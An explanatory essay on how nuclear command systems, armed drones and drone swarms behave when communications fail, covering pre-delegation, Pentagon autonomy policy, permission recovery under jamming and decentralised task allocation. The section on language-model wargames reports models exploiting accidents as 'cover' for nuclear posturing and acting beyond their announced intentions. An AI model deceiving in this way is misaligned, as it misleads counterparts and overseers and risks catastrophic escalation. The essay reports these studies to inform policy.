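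The deterrence argument also requires the enemy to know about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, considered this "utter stupidity". A secret system carries the full risk of a mistaken launch without deterring anyone. However, Feaver and Geers point out that an enemy who knows too much about the arrangements may find a way to defeat them, so a government has reason to withhold some details. It can reveal that a backup exists without revealing where it is or which signals it needs.

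Delegating authority early in a crisis has its own risks. Arceneaux argues that it endangers stability between nuclear-armed states. Narang (2020) adds that some states may change their command arrangements as a crisis unfolds, because their weapons must not fail when needed. Officers would then be using unfamiliar rules just when messages were least reliable. Taking the authority back could also be difficult. In theory the government regains it when contact is restored, but a commander who has already ordered a missile launch cannot undo it.

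A government can get some of the same deterrence by making its forces and communications harder to destroy. Carter notes that missile submarines do not depend on rapid communication or reliable warning, because they can survive the first attack. Their crews can hold fire for days after losing contact while they look for more evidence. Such protection costs much more than pre-delegation, which Feaver and Geers call "essentially free", but their comparison leaves out the expected harm from a mistaken launch.

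### Letting AI decide

In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own dead hand, because new missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces, using responses chosen in advance.

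Such a system would remove delay, but it would still have to make the same inference as the bunker officers. Its designers would have to train it on simulations, because there are no examples of nuclear attacks on a modern state. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that decision-makers in nuclear command need provable guarantees about the worst case, not just good average performance. But a proof covers only the conditions it specifies, and these may not include the first hour of a nuclear war, when sensors are burning out and an opponent is feeding false signals to those still working.

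Governments have so far moved towards promises of human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. It also did not specify which humans, so a launch by a general with pre-delegated authority could comply with it, as could a launch by an officer who turned a key because a screen displayed "attack confirmed".

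US law takes a similar approach. The defence act for 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. An earlier bill would have denied federal money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The act's policy still allows AI to analyse warnings, draft options and route messages, although a mistake in any of these could mislead the person who decides.

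Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement. In the same month, it amended its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use on "reliable data" about a massive launch of aircraft or missiles. Podvig thinks Russia may have added this condition to keep opponents uncertain, and that its basic procedures are probably unchanged. But if Russia did launch on warning, people would have to trust sensors and software before any explosion confirmed an attack.

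Cortino and Murphy (2026), who wrote *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, lead separate projects at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. Cortino's project is about bringing AI into nuclear command, and Murphy's is about keeping crisis communications secure and reliable. More reliable communications would leave fewer silences for people or machines to interpret.

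## Lost communication between opposing forces

Officers in a reserve bunker have to work out whether their own government still exists. The opponent they might fire at can also lose communication with its forces, which have their own defaults for that case. When both sides lose contact with their forces in the same crisis, the outcome depends on both defaults, and each side may be unaware of the other's.

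### Four combinations of defaults

Suppose two rival states, East and West, have missile batteries on opposite shores of a strait. If the batteries lose contact with headquarters, they either hold fire or strike targets chosen in advance. West wants to fly a reconnaissance aircraft along East's coast, so it jams East's military radio for an hour to stop the radar stations from reporting the flight. It has no plan to attack. East responds by jamming West's radio, so neither government can reach its batteries.

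| | East's batteries hold | East's batteries strike |
|---|---|---|
| **West's batteries hold** | Nobody fires, and the governments regain contact when the jamming stops | East fires on West, whose government can decide how to respond once it regains contact |
| **West's batteries strike** | West's batteries fire on East when East jams them in return | Both sides fire, and neither government can stop its own batteries |

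If East's batteries are set to strike when they lose communication, they may fire within minutes, because their crews can't tell whether the jamming covers a reconnaissance flight or an invasion. If only West's batteries are set to do this, West can start a war by jamming an opponent that was not going to shoot. This could happen even if East doesn't jam in return, because West's jammers could block West's own radio by mistake.

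If both sides' batteries are set to fire when they lose contact, one communication failure can set off both. Even if East never jams West, its first missiles may destroy West's radio masts, and West's batteries would then lose contact and fire too.

If links fail by accident, it is safest for both sides to hold fire when they lose contact. Suppose each side independently has a 5% chance of an accidental link failure during a crisis. The chance that an accident leads to firing is zero if both sides would hold, 5% if one would strike, and almost 10% if both would strike.

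But if East's batteries hold fire when they lose contact, West can make them useless by cutting their links just before a real attack. That gives East a reason to have them strike instead. As with Perimeter, this policy can deter West only if West knows about it.

### Plans to attack communications

Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, argues that armed forces plan to attack enemy communications but don't account for the escalation that may follow. During the Cold War, American planners expected a Soviet attack to begin with strikes on Washington and on the telephone and power networks, so that the United States would have to retaliate with a damaged and badly coordinated force.

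Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, thinks planners neglect the consequences partly because they treat conventional and nuclear operations as separate subjects. The two now share systems, including those that warn of missiles, so a civilian leader might approve a "conventional" attack without realising that it would also blind the enemy's nuclear forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who similarly warns that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack such shared systems, and that their nuclear links could degrade badly before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

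An attack can also disrupt communications that it does not target. On 11 September 2001, according to Bracken, it took 14 minutes to get a Federal Aviation Administration representative onto a military conference call about the attacks, and that person knew nothing about the emergency procedures. Meanwhile, the president's aircraft was heading for an air base where crews had been loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an exercise. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, wanted to know why American forces were going on higher alert, but the White House could not put his call through to President Bush.

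Bracken wants military plans to estimate the damage an attack will do to communications, as they already estimate civilian deaths, and to distinguish attacks meant to cause that damage from attacks that cause it as a side effect. Bracken does not want to ban attacks on communications. Outsiders cannot check how far secret plans neglect escalation, so this part of the argument rests on Bracken's knowledge of the field. But the events of 2001 show how easily a government can lose contact with its forces even when nobody has tried to cut the links.

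### The case for disrupting command

The opposite argument is that cutting an enemy's communications could prevent an attack, or end a war sooner and with fewer deaths than destroying its forces would. On this view, an army that can't pass on orders can't coordinate a large attack, and a missile crew waiting for a launch order will not fire if the order never comes.

Cutting the links works only if the isolated units hold. If the attacker gains *S* when they hold and loses *H* when they strike, cutting the links is worthwhile only when the chance that they hold is above *H*/(*S* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *S*, the attacker needs to be more than 90% sure. As with the flood gates, the risk grows with the number of units that could act alone. With 50 units, each independently 98% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 36%.

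The 2026 war with Iran produced evidence for both sides. Early that year, a joint American and Israeli operation killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American radio station WHMI reports that analysts saw a deliberate strategy of striking a hostile regime's leaders while offering a way to end the conflict. Israel Hayom (2026) cites unnamed diplomatic sources who said that many Iranian units had lost contact with the top leadership and that some had stopped functioning, as the strategy's supporters would hope.

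Other units apparently kept firing. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit the Omani port of Duqm and injured a worker, according to The Jerusalem Post, although Oman had mediated Iran's nuclear talks with the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* reports that he described Iran's military units as "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions received in advance.

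Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown an attack on a friendly state. He also said the government had already told the armed forces to choose their targets carefully, so it may not have lost contact with them completely. By 18 March, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026), Iran had fired more than 2,000 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates alone. Isolated units could have fired many of these on old instructions, but a campaign of that size could also mean someone was still directing them.

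The war did not end quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a ceasefire came only in early April and that the Emirates issued new missile alerts in May. The war might have lasted even longer if Iran's command had remained intact, but nobody can test this.

An experiment with human players suggests that being able to disrupt an opponent's command can make a side more aggressive. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 people in 115 teams played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Some teams had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both, and some had neither. Teams that could hack the opponent were drawn to more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. A weakness in a team's own system did not push it to strike first, but did encourage it to delegate launch authority in advance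 and to automate launch.

In the strait, East might therefore switch from holding to striking as soon as it learned that West could jam its links, before West jammed anything. However, the experiment varied the threat to communications and did not test what crews would do after losing them.

### Wargames between language models

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models make the decisions. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model played eight nations for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. Every model escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to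 follow instructions and avoid harm did so in about 7%. In the simulation, actions took effect immediately and there were no random accidents.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added accidental escalation to a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 rungs, running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear rung, the lowest of which was hinting at nuclear use, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of moving the action up by one to three rungs, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

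Accidents happened in 86% of the games. The models could explain them publicly, but sometimes tried to exploit them instead. In one case Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure counts every rung from the first nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher rungs are only threats, so some of these games may not have involved a deliberate strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a limited nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 rungs.

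The rules probably contributed to these results. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and in some scenarios the models were told that backing down would be disastrous. In one, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of running a whole game, and found much less nuclear use. Eight models answered questions about 76 crises. The deciding country varied, and some versions added sentences about threats to national survival. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%.

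The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two isolated batteries using copies of the same model might therefore act differently even if both had the same information.

None of these three studies varied whether messages arrived. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) did not either. It gave models a fixed history of nine rounds and changed only the language of the prompt before a final decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In Payne's accidents, which come closest to a communication failure, one side misreads an action that the other did not intend, but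 both sides still see every action. A direct test would play the same crisis many times while deleting a set share of messages, and would compare models told to hold fire when no messages arrive with models told to strike.

Even that test could not show how often a deployed system would escalate. A military system would have its own instructions, data and limits, and newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested. Officers might also ignore the system's advice, or follow it too readily. The simulations are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. Testers can then check whether those conditions also affect the system that a military intends to use.

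### Hotlines

A hotline is a direct link between two governments. Bracken notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, Washington found it extremely difficult to communicate with Moscow in time. With a hotline, West could tell East that its jamming was not the start of an attack, and East could ask about it before responding.

The line is of little use if the leader is out of reach, as Bush was in 2001. It can also reach someone who does not control the forces. On 17 April 2026, Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz completely open to commercial ships. The next day the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a separate branch of its armed forces, attacked several commercial ships and said that no vessel could pass. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the Guards' commander had probably taken control of the military response and Iran's negotiating position.

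A hotline between the two governments does not reach the batteries. If both sides' batteries strike when they lose contact with command, the governments could agree to a ceasefire within minutes and have no way to order the batteries to stop.

### Separate conventional and nuclear links

If a state's nuclear forces have their own network, an opponent can jam its conventional forces without cutting off its nuclear crews, which removes one route to an unintended nuclear war. According to the Nautilus Institute, changes in how the United States fights conventional wars make it more likely to attack an adversary's nuclear command links, even when it is trying to prevent escalation. Separate networks would make such attacks easier to avoid.

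Separate nuclear networks would also make deliberate attacks easier. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* points out that an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting, and so has more reason to attack the nuclear network. The danger is greatest if that network depends on a few large hubs. Many small hubs with several routes between them would be harder to disable, but this is the most expensive and least efficient design. Separation therefore helps most against an opponent that wants to avoid nuclear war, and it may help an opponent that is planning one.

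### Delays before an automatic response

A battery that would otherwise strike as soon as it lost contact could wait six hours for contact to return. If disruptions end at random and last two hours on average, about 95% would end within that time. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, also guards against a mistaken strike, but it needs sensors, which a delay does not.

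The two-hour average would no longer hold if an opponent knew about the delay. The opponent could jam communications for seven hours to provoke a strike, or attack in the first hour and destroy the battery while it waited. Delays therefore suit submarines better than batteries at known locations.

A delay also creates a deadline, which may matter if a language model is advising the people who are waiting. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A safer design would return to holding when time ran out, unless new evidence of an attack had arrived.

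### Agreed signals

East and West could agree on what certain actions mean. For example, each could announce its reconnaissance flights a day ahead, or promise never to jam one frequency that the other uses to tell its batteries that all is well. Jamming on other frequencies would then be less alarming.

The people who have to interpret a signal may not know about the agreement or, like the crew of B-59, may struggle to recognise the signal. An opponent can abuse a signal, for example by announcing a reconnaissance flight and sending bombers. If the all-clear goes out at fixed times, the opponent knows when to jam it. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, warn that an adversary could time small disruptions for the moments when a team must coordinate, such as a handover or a change of plan, though they give no experimental evidence.

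Announcements may be less trustworthy when language models make them. In Payne's games, Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low. At the highest levels of escalation, 60% of its actions went further than it had announced, and its opponents did not adapt.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers two countries that sign an arms control agreement while each relies on its own AI model to help make decisions. No method currently exists to verify whether such a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. East could let West read the written default for its batteries, but West would still not know what East's model would recommend when radio contact was lost.

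## Armed drones that lose their operator

An armed drone that loses its link needs rules for where to fly, whether it may still attack, and which targets it may attack.

The US rule is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

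### The sentence that disappeared

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not allowed to choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no sentence stating this rule.

Under the 2023 version, an American drone built to choose its own targets when it loses contact still needs senior review, unless another exemption covers it. The old sentence applied to weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. Such a drone fell outside that process, and three senior officials had to approve it before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, and a drone that starts choosing targets when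 its link fails has such a mode.

Suppose an operator sends a drone to destroy one particular radar truck, and the link fails on the way. The table shows how the two versions treat this drone and some other weapons that lose contact.

| What the weapon does without contact | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the truck the operator chose | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
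| Looks for other military trucks and attacks them | Senior approval | Senior approval |
| Keeps shooting down missiles near an uncrewed ship | Senior approval | Ordinary approval, if it counts as operator-supervised |
| Cannot finish an attack in the intended time | Must stop, or seek an operator's input | Must stop, or obtain an operator's input |
| Cannot finish an attack within the intended area | No specific rule | Must stop, or obtain an operator's input |

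An operator can't avoid the senior review by "choosing" every truck of a certain model before launch, because the 2023 version defines a target group as something discrete, such as one formation of tanks, and excludes general types of target. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, but his commentary does not mention the missing sentence, perhaps because the wording about autonomous modes covers most of what that sentence covered. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change".

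### What the new version allows

The 2023 version changes more for weapons that defend something. Under the old version, an autonomous weapon could skip senior review if an operator supervised it and it was protecting a base or vehicle with people on it. Scharre points out that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. These weapons may fire only at equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, but the operator may be able to stop them only through the communications link.

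To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operator stop an attack even after a failure, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Read strictly, that would exclude any weapon that its operator can't stop during jamming. But the directive does not limit how long a weapon can be out of contact, or specify what it must do during that time.

All these weapons must stay within limits on time and place. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that could not finish in time had to stop or "seek" an operator's input. Taken literally, that wording allowed a weapon to request input, receive none and continue. The 2023 version requires it to "obtain" the input, so a weapon that cannot finish in time must stop if its link is dead. Losing the link does not trigger this rule by itself. If an approved autonomous drone loses its link ten minutes into a one-hour mission, it may keep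 choosing targets within its area for the other fifty minutes.

The new version also explains that designers should minimise failures by reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", which rules out choosing the rescue robots' "never act" policy merely because it is the safest. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum standards.

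In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human "in the loop". In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack and an operator fires a missile into an area where communications don't work. The missile finds a target by itself, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz holds that the human judgment the directive requires comes before the launch. Losing contact changes little in this case because the plan never relied on it.

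In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official describes the policy differently, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. A commander who believes it does may not ask what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operator.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest public version.

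The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It calls for AI systems that are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary, but it does not mention lost links. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact, so the update will need a rule for that case if it is to follow the order's definition.

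Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline a week after the order. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops, and that a host country might then expel American forces. That would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by interfering with a hastily fielded weapon.

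In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have a means of ending an attack and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Manual control from a distance needs a working link, so requiring it would not settle what a weapon should do when it loses that link.

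### When permission should come back

Links often drop, return for a few seconds and drop again. Each time contact returns, the software has to determine whether the weapon may attack again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He proposes shrinking a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input, as soon as the evidence behind it gets worse. Under his proposal, the software should restore a lost permission only after the evidence has stayed good for a while, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new approval.

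Consider a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its software allows it to attack only while its link to the operator works, so that the operator can call it off. The operator sees a bus stop beside the target and tries to cancel the attack, but the cancellation needs five seconds of unbroken contact to get through, and an enemy starts jamming the link at that moment.

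| Seconds since the link first failed | Link | If permission returns at once | If permission returns after 30 seconds of unbroken contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 20 | Returns | May attack | May not attack |
| 23 | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 40 | Returns | May attack | May not attack |
| 42 | Fails | May not attack | May not attack |
| 60 | Returns for good | May attack | May not attack |
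| 65 | Cancellation arrives | Attack cancelled | Attack cancelled |

If permission returns at once, the munition can hit the bus during three periods of three, two and five seconds, the last ending when the cancellation arrives. With the 30-second delay, it cannot hit the bus at any point. If the operator had not cancelled, permission would have returned at 90 seconds.

Oktenli calls this rapid switching "permission flapping". Engineers prevent a similar problem in thermostats by setting the heating to come on at 19 degrees, for example, and go off at 21, so that it does not keep switching around a single temperature.

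The right delay depends partly on how long the gaps in the jamming last. If the gaps end at random and last three seconds on average, about 3.6% of them last at least ten seconds. Over 20 gaps, a ten-second delay would have a 52% chance of restoring permission too early at least once. With a 30-second delay, the chance is about 0.1%.

The delay also stops the weapon from attacking for 30 seconds after every real recovery. This may not matter for a munition that can circle for an hour, but a gun defending a ship against a missile 20 seconds away could not fire in time. Oktenli therefore wants each type of weapon and mission to have its own recovery rule.

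A delay works less well against an opponent who controls when the jamming pauses. Someone who learns that the munition waits for 30 seconds can stop jamming for 31 seconds while a decoy or a civilian vehicle is in view. Requiring a second sensor to agree makes this harder, since the opponent has to fool both sensors. Requiring an authenticated message from the operator makes it harder still, but then the weapon cannot regain permission while the link is down.

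Approval should also lapse if the facts behind it change. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck, smoke hides the truck for a few seconds, and the tracking software then locks on to a similar one. Under Oktenli's proposal, the approval would not carry over to the second truck. It would also lapse if the weapon's software or navigation data changed before the attack.

Finally, Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule by jamming a weapon in pulses and recording its permission state from moment to moment. They would also check whether the jamming confused its target recognition. The Pentagon already requires tests against electronic attack, but Oktenli says it has not made the permission state a standard measurement.

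Cutting permission at once also requires the software to detect that something is wrong. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a related policy in a simulation of software agents. The policy restricted authority promptly when conditions deteriorated suddenly, but when the same deterioration came gradually, the restriction did not trigger and the policy left too much authority in place for most of the decline. A simpler rule that treated loss and recovery alike did better in the gradual case. The simulation used synthetic data and no real agent, so it is weak evidence about weapons, but a jammer that raised its power slowly could exploit the same weakness in a drone. A fixed limit, such as forbidding attacks whenever the drone's position is uncertain by more than 20 metres, would help because it does not depend on how quickly the uncertainty grew.

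### Whether jamming creates a sanctuary

If jamming takes away a drone's permission to attack, an enemy can protect its forces by continuously jamming the area around them. Oktenli replies that the drone should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence that has failed. It could still navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data and move to a better position. It might even attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

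The sanctuary would be incomplete in any case. Under both versions of the US directive, a drone may still attack a target that its operator chose before the link failed, so jamming mainly protects targets that move or that nobody had found by then. Continuous jamming also reveals roughly where the jammer is. A drone that can still sense could locate the jammer and fly out of its range to report the position, and artillery could then destroy the jammer.

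That may be too slow. If the enemy needs one night to move a column of tanks across a bridge, a drone that watches them cross and reports in the morning has not stopped them. Oktenli's reply makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but jamming still gives them some protection, and commanders who adopt the proposal have to accept that some targets will escape.

Oktenli also argues that leaving a weapon's authority unchanged when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is convincing when smoke or decoys confuse the sensors, but less so when only the radio fails, because the drone's camera still works as well as before. In that case, the drone has lost the operator's check on its choice of target.

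The value of that check depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a drone over a busy road proposes 100 vehicles as targets, ten of them civilian, and the operator catches nine of the mistakes. The drone would attack one civilian vehicle with the link and all ten without it. Over open sea, where it might misidentify one ship in a thousand, the operator would have far fewer mistakes to catch. Horowitz similarly expects autonomous weapons to do better against ships and aircraft than when they must judge whether a particular person is a combatant. A designer could therefore let a drone that has lost contact attack warships but not vehicles on a road.

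Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any human approving the targets. Ukraine has not confirmed this, and its official policy forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack. If the account is true, the drones were meant to operate without communications, so jamming could not have made them hold fire.

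Such an attack is hard to investigate because there may be no operator's log or video. The US Senate draft would require weapons to keep records, but a drone that explodes on its target while out of contact destroys its own copy of them. Investigators would have to rely on the data it sent before the link went down.

### What governments want

International debate is mostly about human control in general, but the positions imply different rules for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. The weapon has to stop if a human must be able to intervene throughout an attack, but it can continue if a human only has to make the decision before launch.

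The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommended that humans supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time. An operator cannot remotely deactivate a drone after losing contact with it, so this last recommendation suggests that the drone should stop when contact fails.

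Many governments want similar rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a September 2025 joint statement. Several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control at talks in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, Horowitz explains, opposes "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. Some missiles are unsupervised after launch, and few people think they should be illegal. But a missile usually reaches its target within minutes, while a drone may circle for hours, and in that time soldiers can surrender or an ambulance can arrive. The longer a weapon is out of contact, the less the decision to launch it reflects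 the scene below.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) takes a position between these two. It accepts that commanders will sometimes be far from their weapons in place and time, and proposes that they give instructions in advance so that they remain responsible. A patient's written wishes similarly guide doctors when the patient can't speak. Like pre-delegation, such instructions work only as far as the commander foresaw the situation.

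Small Wars Journal lists the United States, China and Russia as the main powers resisting new binding rules, because they want to keep their freedom of action and military advantage. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that all three, along with Israel, refused to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, a group of government experts had a three-year mandate from 2024 to develop recommendations before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. Small Wars Journal reported in August that years of discussion had produced no binding rules. A growing number of states supported negotiating a new treaty, while others argued that existing humanitarian law was enough.

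Even without a treaty, governments could agree on a default for weapons that lose contact with their operators. For example, they could recommend that a weapon choose no new targets until an operator reaches it again. States would have trouble checking whether others followed the recommendation. Inspectors can count drones and examine their warheads, but a software update the next day could change what those drones do when their link fails.

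## Drone swarms under jamming

A drone that has lost contact with its operator may still be able to communicate with the other drones in its swarm. The drones use these links to divide a job among themselves without a central controller. Jamming can break the links and split working drones into groups that cannot reach each other, which engineers call a partition. Each group must then decide whether to take over the work of the drones it cannot reach or leave it to them.

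### How a swarm shares tasks

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which works like an auction without an auctioneer. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes CBBA as a cornerstone of the field.

Each drone builds a bundle, an ordered list of the tasks it plans to do. It adds tasks one at a time, choosing whichever would raise its score most, and that increase becomes its bid. The drone then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has on record for every task, along with the bidder's identity. The neighbours pass this on, so a drone can receive bids from drones it has no direct link to. A drone that has been outbid on a task drops that task and every task it added afterwards, then bids again. The swarm repeats these steps until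 the bundles stop changing.

Suppose four drones are searching a valley for a missing hiker. The valley has four areas in a row: a farm, a lake, a mill and a quarry. Neighbouring areas are ten minutes' flight apart, except the mill and the quarry, which are nine minutes apart. Searching an area takes 20 minutes. Each drone may list two areas, and its bid for an area is 60 minus the number of minutes before it could get there.

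| Drone | Minutes to farm, lake, mill, quarry | First list, with bids | List once the bidding settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 7, 17, 26 | Farm 57, lake 27 | Farm 57 |
| B | 4, 6, 16, 25 | Farm 56, lake 26 | Lake 54 |
| C | 21, 11, 1, 8 | Mill 59, quarry 30 | Mill 59 |
| D | 27, 17, 7, 2 | Quarry 58, mill 29 | Quarry 58 |

A and B both want the farm, and A's bid is one point higher, so B gives up the farm. B also drops its bid of 26 for the lake, which assumed that it would search the farm first. B can now fly straight to the lake, so it raises its bid to 54, and A gives up the lake. The drones finish all four areas within 26 minutes of takeoff.

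*Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues, 2010) gives a limit on the number of bidding rounds. The limit is either the number of tasks or the number of drones times the length of a list, whichever is larger, multiplied by the most links a message has to cross. Here that is eight rounds if all four drones can hear each other, and 24 if they form a chain. The limit holds only if a drone's bid for one task never rises because it has taken on another.

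CBBA also requires messages to reach every drone eventually. As Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CC-OPI*, it can cope with links that come and go, provided that the links available over some limited period would together connect the whole swarm. A jammer that keeps two groups apart for the whole mission breaks that condition.

### Keeping the plan or taking over

Suppose that 15 minutes after takeoff, jamming cuts A and B off from C and D. If every drone follows the last plan and all four are working, they still search each area once. But if C and D have crashed, no drone finishes searching the mill or the quarry.

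A and B could instead treat the silent drones' areas as unclaimed and bid for them. B would go to the mill after finishing the lake, A would go to the quarry after finishing the farm, and they would complete the search by minute 72. If C and D are still working and follow the same rule, they will take over the farm and the lake, and the swarm will search the whole valley twice.

Let *q* be the chance that a silent partner cannot finish its area. Let *U* be the benefit of searching an area that would otherwise go unsearched, and *K* the cost of searching one that the partner has already covered. Taking over is better when

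*qU* > (1 − *q*)*K*,

or when *q* is above *K*/(*U* + *K*). In a search, *K* is usually small. The drone uses some battery, and its second look may even find a hiker that the first drone missed. If *U* is 20 and *K* is 1, the drones should take over whenever there is more than about a 5% chance that their partners are lost.

The calculation changes if the drones might collide. In this example, C leaves the mill for the lake at minute 21, and B leaves the lake for the mill at minute 26. If all the drones fly straight at the same height, B and C will meet head-on at minute 28.5, and A and D will meet at minute 37. If each takeover carries a 2% chance of a collision, and a collision counts as a loss of 500 on the same scale, *K* rises from 1 to 11. Taking over is then worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is lost exceeds about 35%. Operators could remove most of this danger by giving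 each drone its own altitude before takeoff.

If the drones know they are being jammed, silence is only weak evidence that a partner has gone down, so *q* should stay close to its earlier value, perhaps 1% over a quiet valley and far more if whoever is jamming them is also shooting. Some server clusters avoid duplicate work by letting only a group with a majority of the servers continue, but if jamming split four drones into two pairs, neither pair would have a majority and the whole search would stop. In an armed swarm, a drone taking over a partner's target would also need permission to fire.

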